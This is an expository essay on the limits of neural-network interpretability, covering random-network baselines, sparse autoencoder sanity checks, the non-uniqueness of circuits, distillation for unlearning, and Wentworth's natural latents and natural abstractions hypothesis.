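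*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a 2009 study in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis found brain regions that seemed to respond to the emotions in the pictures. The paper reports a similar experiment on a randomly initialised BERT, using 300 sentences from film reviews. A simple probe on the network's vectors predicted the sentiment of the reviews with better than trivial accuracy.

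Even a random network usually gives different words different vectors, so a probe can learn that "awful" goes with bad reviews. The information comes from the input, and the network doesn't need training to preserve it.

*Control tasks* address a different worry, that the probe learns the task itself. The researcher trains the same kind of probe on random labels, such as one assigned to each word. If the probe learns these too, its accuracy on the real labels is weak evidence of how the network organises information.

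Sparse autoencoders have a similar problem. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained them on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on copies with random weights. They scored each feature by prompting a language model to explain when the feature is active, then checking whether the explanation helps identify correctly marked examples. In many settings, features from random networks scored about as well as those from trained ones, especially in the larger models. Scores fell to near chance only when each occurrence of a token got a new random vector, which destroys the link between the vectors and the text.

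The kinds of features did differ. Features in random networks tended to respond to one token or a few at every depth, while those in trained networks responded to a wider range of tokens in later layers, as one would expect of more abstract features. Heap and colleagues therefore criticize the scores and don't conclude that autoencoders find nothing in trained models.

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the trained language model and randomised part of the autoencoder instead. In one version, the dictionary could move only slightly from its random starting directions. These restricted autoencoders scored 0.87 for interpretability and 0.73 for targeted edits to the model's output, while fully trained ones scored 0.90 and 0.72. In a simulation with 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions, three of four autoencoder designs recovered only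 7–9% of the features while explaining about 71% of the variance.

So a feature with a good score may get its direction from the autoencoder's random initialization rather than from the text or the network. Comparing several autoencoders trained on the same network with different initializations would help detect this.

### Present but unused

Even a probe that passes these controls shows only that the information is present. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* describes a common error in the field, in which researchers measure whether a concept is linearly readable but report that the network computes it.

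Properties of a network are easier to connect to properties of its training distribution at the final layer, because the score of a probe with weights in 𝓜 can't change unless the network's predictions change.

In earlier layers, only an intervention can show that the network uses a direction. Hernandez and colleagues provided such evidence with edits that changed the instrument GPT-J attributed to Miles Davis. A failed intervention is harder to interpret, because networks often have several pathways that are each sufficient for the same behaviour. If the intervention removes a pathway that the network uses, another can compensate and the output may not change.

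### Many circuits in one network

For circuits, even knowing the complete network may not be enough to determine a single explanation. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network to compute XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network had two hidden layers of three neurons each, small enough for them to check every possible circuit.

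One experiment found 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly after the rest of the network was removed. On average, each circuit had 536 consistent interpretations as a combination of logic gates. A second search started from two candidate algorithms and looked for neurons that behaved like each algorithm's intermediate steps, even under interventions. It found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm.

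The counts overstate the disagreement somewhat. Adding an unnecessary connection to a working circuit can give another working circuit, so many of the 85 circuits may be near-copies. XOR also has only four possible inputs, so it constrains the explanations only weakly. When Méloux and colleagues trained networks on several logic gates at once, the number of explanations fell, but it didn't fall significantly further beyond four gates. Larger networks had more explanations. The median number of circuit interpretations was 38 with two neurons per hidden layer and about 910,000 with five.

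They could not enumerate circuits in a large network, but they found 3,209 valid circuits in the last few layers of a bigger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones. Whether language models have the same problem is unknown.

Here, the network is fixed, and the criteria for a good explanation don't determine which candidate is correct. Stricter criteria, such as requiring an explanation to account for the parts of the network it leaves out, could perhaps eliminate some candidates. This non-uniqueness differs from that of equivalent models, where each network may have a definite structure but the structures may differ between networks.

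### Same outputs, different insides

Exactly equivalent networks are rare in practice, but *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) describes a pair that is nearly equivalent. The first came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors evolved pictures by choosing which ones to breed. A small network generated each picture by mapping each pixel's coordinates to its colour, and this network's picture was a skull. The second network had the same architecture but started from new random weights, and it learned by gradient descent to reproduce the skull almost perfectly.

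The picture's pixels are the only inputs that matter here, so one can compare the two networks' behaviour completely. Their insides looked very different. In the evolved network, most neurons had activation patterns symmetric about the middle of the face, and changing a single weight might widen the mouth or close one eye. In the trained network, the patterns were an irregular patchwork, and changing a weight distorted the skull. Kumar and colleagues call this patchwork a *fractured entangled representation*, because the network handles one regularity in several disconnected pieces, which also interfere with unrelated regularities. They chose which weights to display so as to show both networks at their best, but published the full set.

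The experiment shows that networks with identical behaviour can respond very differently to editing. Each network produces a single picture, so the experiment doesn't show that language models are fractured.

Two networks that compute the same function can respond differently to further training. Suppose a network multiplies its input by a and then by b. It computes the same function with a = b = 1 as with a = 10 and b = 0.1. A small step of gradient descent changes the product ab in proportion to a² + b², which is 2 for the equal weights and about 100 for the unequal ones. At the same learning rate, the same example therefore changes the product about 50 times as much in the second network.

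In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) trained one language model with 100 million parameters on English and Korean, and another, the oracle, on English only. To remove the bilingual model's Korean, they trained it to imitate the oracle's outputs on both languages until the two were nearly indistinguishable. When they then fine-tuned both on Korean, the formerly bilingual model learned it much faster than the oracle. A randomly initialized network that had been trained to imitate the same oracle learned Korean about as slowly as the oracle did. The results were similar when the skill to remove was multiplication and division.

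The models' outputs were not exactly equal. Kullback–Leibler divergence barely constrains the log-odds between unlikely tokens, so traces of Korean might have remained in the learned distribution as well as in the weights. Either way, matching the outputs of a safe model isn't enough to remove a dangerous capability. Lee, Foote and colleagues recommend suppressing the capability and then training a new or partly randomised network to imitate the resulting model.

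In *Are UFOs Real?*, Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026) tried to change a network's internal activations. During training, a second network learned to compress these activations, and the first network had to keep them easy to compress. On a picture of a butterfly, this method gave nearly the same output as ordinary training but more regular activation patterns.

They also trained small transformers to divide numbers modulo 97. Such networks often memorise the training problems long before they can solve new ones. With the extra pressure towards regularity, the typical transformer needed only about one-twelfth as many of its own training steps to solve new problems. Before that point, two networks can agree on every training problem and still disagree on new ones, so a network's organisation can influence which distribution it eventually learns.

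### Which findings matter

Findings about the training distribution last longer than findings about a particular network. In their survey, Lee and colleagues compare interpretability with physics, where the universe doesn't change while researchers study it. Language models go out of date, and evidence for a linear feature in one model may not apply to the next. A property that depends only on the distribution should reappear in any later model whose log-odds are close enough, so it is a better basis for general claims about language.

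But such a property can't reveal anything that isn't already in the outputs, so a monitor that reads a final-layer probe in 𝓜 could in principle use the next-token probabilities alone. Someone who wants to edit a fact, predict the effects of fine-tuning or check whether a capability is really gone needs to know about the network itself, beyond its outputs.

Unfamiliar inputs are a less clear case. Kumar and colleagues suspect that fractured representations make models unreliable where training data are sparse. They cite GPT-3, which correctly added up 3 pencils, 2 pens and 4 erasers in all three trials, but each time gave 10 as the total number of animals for 3 chickens, 2 ducks and 4 geese. Yet this error is part of GPT-3's learned distribution, so any model equivalent to it in every context would make the same mistake, even if its representations were not fractured.

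Differences inside networks can matter for unfamiliar inputs only if the models' predictions agree on the inputs researchers have compared and diverge on others. This is usually the case, because nobody can compare two language models on every string. Testing GPT-3's addition only with pencils would not have revealed the problem with chickens, but a researcher who knew that it added different kinds of objects in different ways would have had a reason to look for the problem.

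## Shared linear structure as evidence for natural abstractions

If every accurate model of human text has some property, that property may reflect the world the text describes. This would fit the *natural abstractions hypothesis*. In AI alignment researcher John Wentworth's summary, most human concepts condense the information about one part of the world that is relevant to distant parts, and many kinds of mind would arrive at roughly the same concepts.

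In *Alignment By Default* (2020), Wentworth gives trees as an example. The exact position of each molecule in a tree has effects elsewhere, but noise from the surrounding air soon drowns out those effects. The concept "tree" leaves out such details and keeps the information that helps predict distant things, including other trees.

Wentworth's evidence for natural abstractions is the simple structure that interpretability researchers find in neural networks. A simulation of every molecule in a forest could predict the forest without containing any simple variable for "tree". Yet neural networks trained only to predict often have one, such as a single neuron or a direction in activation space. This happens across various architectures and datasets, so Wentworth concludes that "tree" is a natural abstraction. If human values were represented as simply, developers could perhaps find them in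 a trained network and use them as its goal. Wentworth gave a 70% chance that a broad class of predictive systems would represent human values simply, but only about a 10% chance that AI would be aligned "by default" this way.

*Natural Abstractions*, a 2023 review by Chan, Lang and Jenner, separates the claim that many cognitive systems learn similar abstractions from the claim that a particular mathematical definition captures them. Directions that match across models are evidence for the first claim at most, and the second needs a definition precise enough to test.

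### Natural latents

A *latent* is a variable that a model uses to explain its observations without observing it directly. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, consider two observed parts of the world, X₁ and X₂, and call a latent Λ *natural* if it meets two conditions:

- **Mediation:** given Λ, X₁ and X₂ are independent, so Λ accounts for everything that one reveals about the other.
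- **Redundancy:** X₁ alone determines Λ, and so does X₂ alone.

Each condition can hold approximately. The mediation error ε_med is the information that X₁ and X₂ carry about each other once we know Λ. The redundancy error ε_red is the average uncertainty about Λ that remains after seeing only one of X₁ and X₂. Both are measured in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty about a fair coin toss.

Suppose a bag contains equal numbers of two kinds of coin. One kind lands heads 90% of the time and the other 10%. Someone draws a coin and tosses it 20 times. Let X₁ be the first ten tosses and X₂ the last ten.

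| Candidate latent | Mediation error | Redundancy error |
|---|---|---|
| The kind of coin | 0 | 0.003 |
| A constant | 0.99 | 0 |
| The full list of the first ten tosses | 0 | 4.7 |

Only the kind of coin does well on both conditions. The constant explains nothing, and the full list contains details that the last ten tosses don't reveal. Each part also has to contain enough tosses. With one toss in each, the redundancy error for the kind of coin would rise to 0.47 bits. *Natural Latents: The Math*, an introductory post, similarly notes that two tosses of a coin with an unknown bias have no good natural latent.

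If a coin's bias can be any number between 0 and 1, no finite number of tosses reveals it exactly. Wentworth and Lorell therefore take two batches of 1,000 tosses and ask whether most tosses in the first batch landed heads. The second batch almost always has the same majority unless the bias is close to one half, so the redundancy error is only 0.058 bits.

### Latents that every explanation must contain

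Suppose two agents, Alice and Bob, assign the same probabilities to X₁ and X₂ but explain them with different latents, Λ_A and Λ_B. Wentworth and Lorell prove that if Alice's latent satisfies redundancy and Bob's satisfies mediation, then Alice's latent is a function of Bob's.

In the exact case, a short proof shows that Λ_B determines Λ_A. By redundancy, Λ_A = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂) for some functions f₁ and f₂. Since X₁ and X₂ are independent given Λ_B, so are f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂). Both equal Λ_A, so Λ_A is independent of itself given Λ_B, which is possible only if it is constant given Λ_B.

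In the approximate case, the errors add up. The uncertainty about Alice's latent that remains when we know Bob's is at most

H(Λ_A | Λ_B) ≤ ε_med + 2ε_red,

where ε_med is the error for Bob's latent and ε_red the error for Alice's. For the two kinds of coin, this is about 0.005 bits if Bob's latent mediates exactly. For the majority of 1,000 tosses, it is about 0.12 bits.

*Why Care About Natural Latents?* applies this to a neural network. Alice thinks a series of numbers comes from a biased die, while Bob predicts the same numbers with a large network. If a researcher finds activations in the network that make the first 100 numbers independent of the next 100, those activations must approximately encode the die's bias, whatever else they encode.

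Wentworth and Lorell also prove a converse. Bob could choose X₁ itself as his latent, because X₁ and X₂ are independent given X₁. He could also choose X₂. So for Alice's latent to be a function of Bob's whichever mediator he picks, X₁ and X₂ must each determine it on their own. If her latent also mediates, it is natural. When both agents' latents are natural, each is a function of the other, and they differ only in how they label the same possibilities.

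Exact natural latents are rare. If every combination of X₁ and X₂ is possible, then f₁(x₁) = f₂(x₂) for every pair of values, so both functions are constant. A softmax model gives every passage a positive probability, so unless two passages are independent, it can have only approximate natural latents between them. *Approximate natural latents have exact prices* (2026) calls exact natural latents "measure-zero objects", which a little noise destroys.

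The theorem's conclusion can also fail when Alice and Bob agree only approximately. *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* describes two strings of a million bits each. Alice is almost certain that the second string copies the first, and Bob is almost certain that the two are independent. Each gives the other's view a probability of 2⁻⁵⁰, about one in a quadrillion. Alice's natural latent is the whole string and Bob's is a constant, so they differ by a million bits. Yet the Kullback–Leibler divergence between their distributions is only about 50 bits in either direction. Two language models with a divergence of a tenth of a bit per token would reach a total of 50 bits after 500 tokens.

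The post offers a partial fix that builds each agent's latent by resampling each string conditional on the other. The new latents still differ by about a million bits, but what they imply about the strings differs by only about 100 bits.

### Comparison with the all-or-none theorem

| | All-or-none theorem | Theorem on natural latents |
|---|---|---|
| What is held fixed | All next-token probabilities in all contexts | The probabilities of two chosen observables |
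| Further conditions | Softmax outputs; the linear formula uses only the effective subspaces | Alice's latent is natural; Bob's latent mediates |
| What must be shared | Whether the replies to a query are linear in the embedding | The information in Alice's latent |
| Up to which transformations | Invertible linear maps between the effective subspaces | Any function from Bob's latent to Alice's, or any one-to-one function if both are natural |

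The difference in the last row is large in practice. In Othello, if the players choose legal moves at random, the position and the player to move mediate exactly between past and future moves. Under the theorem on natural latents, recording the discs as black and white gives the same information as recording them as mine and yours, but the linear probes of Nanda and colleagues worked well only with mine and yours.

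Distribution-equivalent language models automatically meet one condition of the theorem on natural latents. The probability of a passage is the product of its next-token probabilities, so these models assign the same joint probability to any two passages. But applying the theorem to a model's complete final vector reveals little. Nikolaou and colleagues proved that this vector practically always determines the entire text so far. It therefore contains every natural latent between that text and what follows, but so does the text itself. The theorem is more informative about a small part of the vector that still mediates between the text so far and what follows.

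**Linear structure without a natural latent.** Marconato and colleagues point out that their definitions apply to any strings, so the difference between "1fv0sywi" and "eq2op3te" could be parallel to the difference between two other random strings. Each line of a hypothetical file has a letter, H or T with equal probability, followed by one of four nonsense tokens. The token is one of the first two half the time and one of the last two otherwise. After H, the first token is four times as likely as the second, and the third is twice as likely as the fourth. After T, both ratios are reversed.

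The first pair's log-odds are always twice the second pair's, so the two pairs' unembedding differences are parallel within 𝓝 in every model that makes these predictions after a letter. But the letter and the token have no exact natural latent, because every letter-token combination is possible and the two are not independent. The letter mediates between the two, but the token alone leaves 0.82 of a maximum 1 bit of uncertainty about the letter.

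**A natural latent without linear structure.** A staircase lamp has two switches and is on when both are in the same position. One passage of a text gives the switch positions, and a later passage describes the staircase as lit or dark. Whether the lamp is on is a natural latent between the two passages. We can determine it from either passage, and once we know it, the switch positions don't help us predict the later passage.

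Let x₁ and x₂ be 1 for a switch that is up and −1 for one that is down. Suppose that the word right after the first passage hints at one switch or the other, so that one pair of tokens has log-odds x₁ and another has log-odds x₂. If the log-odds of "yes" after "Is the lamp on?" are 4x₁x₂, they are not an affine function of x₁ and x₂. All equivalent models then have the same natural latent, but none of them represents the query linearly within 𝓜. (With softmax outputs, the latent is only approximately natural, because the model never quite rules out a dark staircase.)

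### The argument from shared directions

To argue from a linear feature in language models to a natural abstraction, as Wentworth does for neural networks in general, one needs four premises:

1. Different models have the same linear feature.
2. Models that learned from different data would have it too.
3. The feature summarises something that connects separate parts of the world.
4. People use the same summary.

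The first premise is well supported in some cases. For example, probes for truth and sentiment transfer between the middle layers of Llama, Qwen and Gemma. For final-layer features, identifiability can make the premise certain, because a property that passes the all-or-none test holds in every model with the same distribution.

However, this certainty makes agreement less useful as evidence for the other premises. If the distribution guarantees that a second model has the feature, researchers will find it there whether or not the concept is natural. A thousand equivalent models would provide no more evidence than one. To learn more, researchers need to compare models that aren't guaranteed to agree.

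### Agreement across different data

Llama, Qwen and Gemma come from different companies, but their training texts probably overlap heavily. A feature they share could come from the habits and errors of people who write online. For example, a direction for "commonly believed" could transfer between models just as well as a direction for "true".

One reply is that the text is itself evidence about the world, because millions of people wrote it about the same things. The circle of months that Karkada and colleagues found supports this reply, since the seasons affect what people write about each month. But some regularities are conventions of writing, such as the link between language and capitalisation that Park and colleagues found. Models of text can agree on both kinds of regularity, so their agreement doesn't show which kind they have learned.

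Agreement between models trained on different data would be stronger evidence. As an invented example, suppose that two models trained on the same text would share a feature 95% of the time if it reflected the world and 90% of the time if it were a quirk of the text. Finding the feature in both would then move even odds that it reflects the world to only 1.06 to 1. If the second model had learned from images instead, the figures might be 60% and 5%, and the same finding would move even odds to 12 to 1. The match with the image model is more informative because a quirk of written text is unlikely to appear in images.

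The best-known claim of this kind is the *Platonic representation hypothesis*, which Huh, Cheung and colleagues proposed in 2024. It holds that neural networks with different objectives, data and modalities "are converging to a shared statistical model of reality" (quoted in *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis*, 2026). Wentworth and Lorell cite the 2024 work as evidence that networks develop common internal representations.

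Later work has weakened the evidence. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) show that common similarity scores can rise just because networks get wider or deeper. When they corrected for this by comparing each score with those for randomly permuted data, most of the apparent convergence in the overall arrangement of the vectors disappeared. Networks still matched, even across modalities, in which inputs were close neighbours, but not in how far apart those inputs were.

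Agreement about nearest neighbours differs from the agreement that the all-or-none theorem guarantees. For example, among the points (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 2), the nearest neighbour of the first is the second. Multiplying the first coordinate by 3 makes the third point the nearest instead, although linear probes work as well as before. Conversely, bending a row of evenly spaced points into a half-circle preserves nearest neighbours, but no linear map can produce that bend. So Gröger and colleagues' result supports the idea that models group things similarly, but it isn't direct evidence for shared linear features.

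Other critics ask what the models are supposed to converge to. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) finds no consensus on the answer. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* accepts that embeddings align but objects that a probability distribution over events in the world is not a representation, so representations can't converge to it.

*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) raises the *disjunction problem* from the philosophy of mind. If a mental state occurs in response to both horses and cows on a dark night, why does it represent "horse" and not "horse or cow on a dark night"? Measuring correlations between vectors can't settle this, because the vectors of two networks that both confuse cows with horses would correlate perfectly. The same problem arises in deciding whether a vector represents truth or common belief. Using images as well as text would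 help only when the two kinds of data lead to different mistakes, and they may share some biases because people choose what to photograph as well as what to write about.

### Which features and which directions

The third premise is that a feature connects separate parts of the world, which linearity does not guarantee, as the nonsense tokens show. Researchers could test this premise with the redundancy condition, which alone is enough to make a feature a function of every latent that mediates. They could apply a probe to two separate passages of a document and check whether the results match.

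The language of a novel would pass this test, since a reader can identify it from nearly any paragraph, but the letter in the file of nonsense tokens would fail. The language is not a complete natural latent, because the paragraphs also share a topic and the author's style.

The truth of a single statement, which is represented by one of the best-studied directions in language models, probably isn't a natural latent either, at least between statements in the same article. False mentions tended to cluster in the news articles that Ravfogel and colleagues studied, but even in an article with one false mention, any other mention was still very likely to be true. Truth might still be a natural latent between other parts of the world, such as a statement about a city and a map that shows the city.

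Even if a feature passes, identifiability doesn't determine which directions count as concepts. An invertible matrix gives every direction in 𝓜 a counterpart, so a direction that arbitrarily mixes English with formality carries over as well as one for English alone.

Natural latents have a similar ambiguity. Suppose two letters in a correspondence are always in the same language, English or French, and are always equally formal. The natural latent between them has four possible values. We can describe these values with two questions, "Is it English?" and "Is it formal?", or replace the second with "Is it either formal English or informal French?" Both descriptions contain the same information, so the theorem gives no reason to prefer either.

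The best reply is to compare more than one pair of observables. If another pair of writers always use the same language but choose their formality independently, only the language connects their letters, so this pair distinguishes language from formality. *Why Care About Natural Latents?* similarly suggests that everyday concepts will require several latents, with different conditions for each. This is still a research plan, and no theorem yet shows that it would recover the vocabulary of ordinary concepts.

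### People and language models

People don't learn about the world by predicting tokens, and they have no table of log-odds over a fixed vocabulary. The all-or-none theorem therefore can't show that a person and a language model share a concept.

The theorem on natural latents is more flexible because it requires Alice and Bob to agree about only two observables. They can learn from different sources and disagree about everything else. In principle, Alice could be a person and Bob a language model. If the person's concept were redundant between two passages and some of the model's activations mediated between those passages, the activations would have to encode the concept.

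But a person and a model rarely assign exactly the same probabilities. According to one reply in the comments on the online version of *Natural Latents*, the theorems aren't always robust when agents agree only approximately, although a version based on algorithmic information theory is. A commenter adds that people often care about things that typical sensors don't determine even approximately. According to another reply, anyone who applies the theory directly to language models is probably "very deeply confused about natural abstractions".

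Some evidence for the fourth premise also doesn't depend on either theorem. Wentworth and Lorell note that babies learn new words from a handful of examples, so they must already have narrowed down the possible meanings before they hear the word. This suggests that people share many concepts before language teaches them. Linear probes trained on human labels work in many language models, so these models contain information that closely matches at least some human concepts.

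Such probes can't show how typical these concepts are of what a model has learned, because researchers usually start with a human concept and then look for it. The Othello network, for example, linearly encoded different labels from the ones that first seemed natural to researchers.
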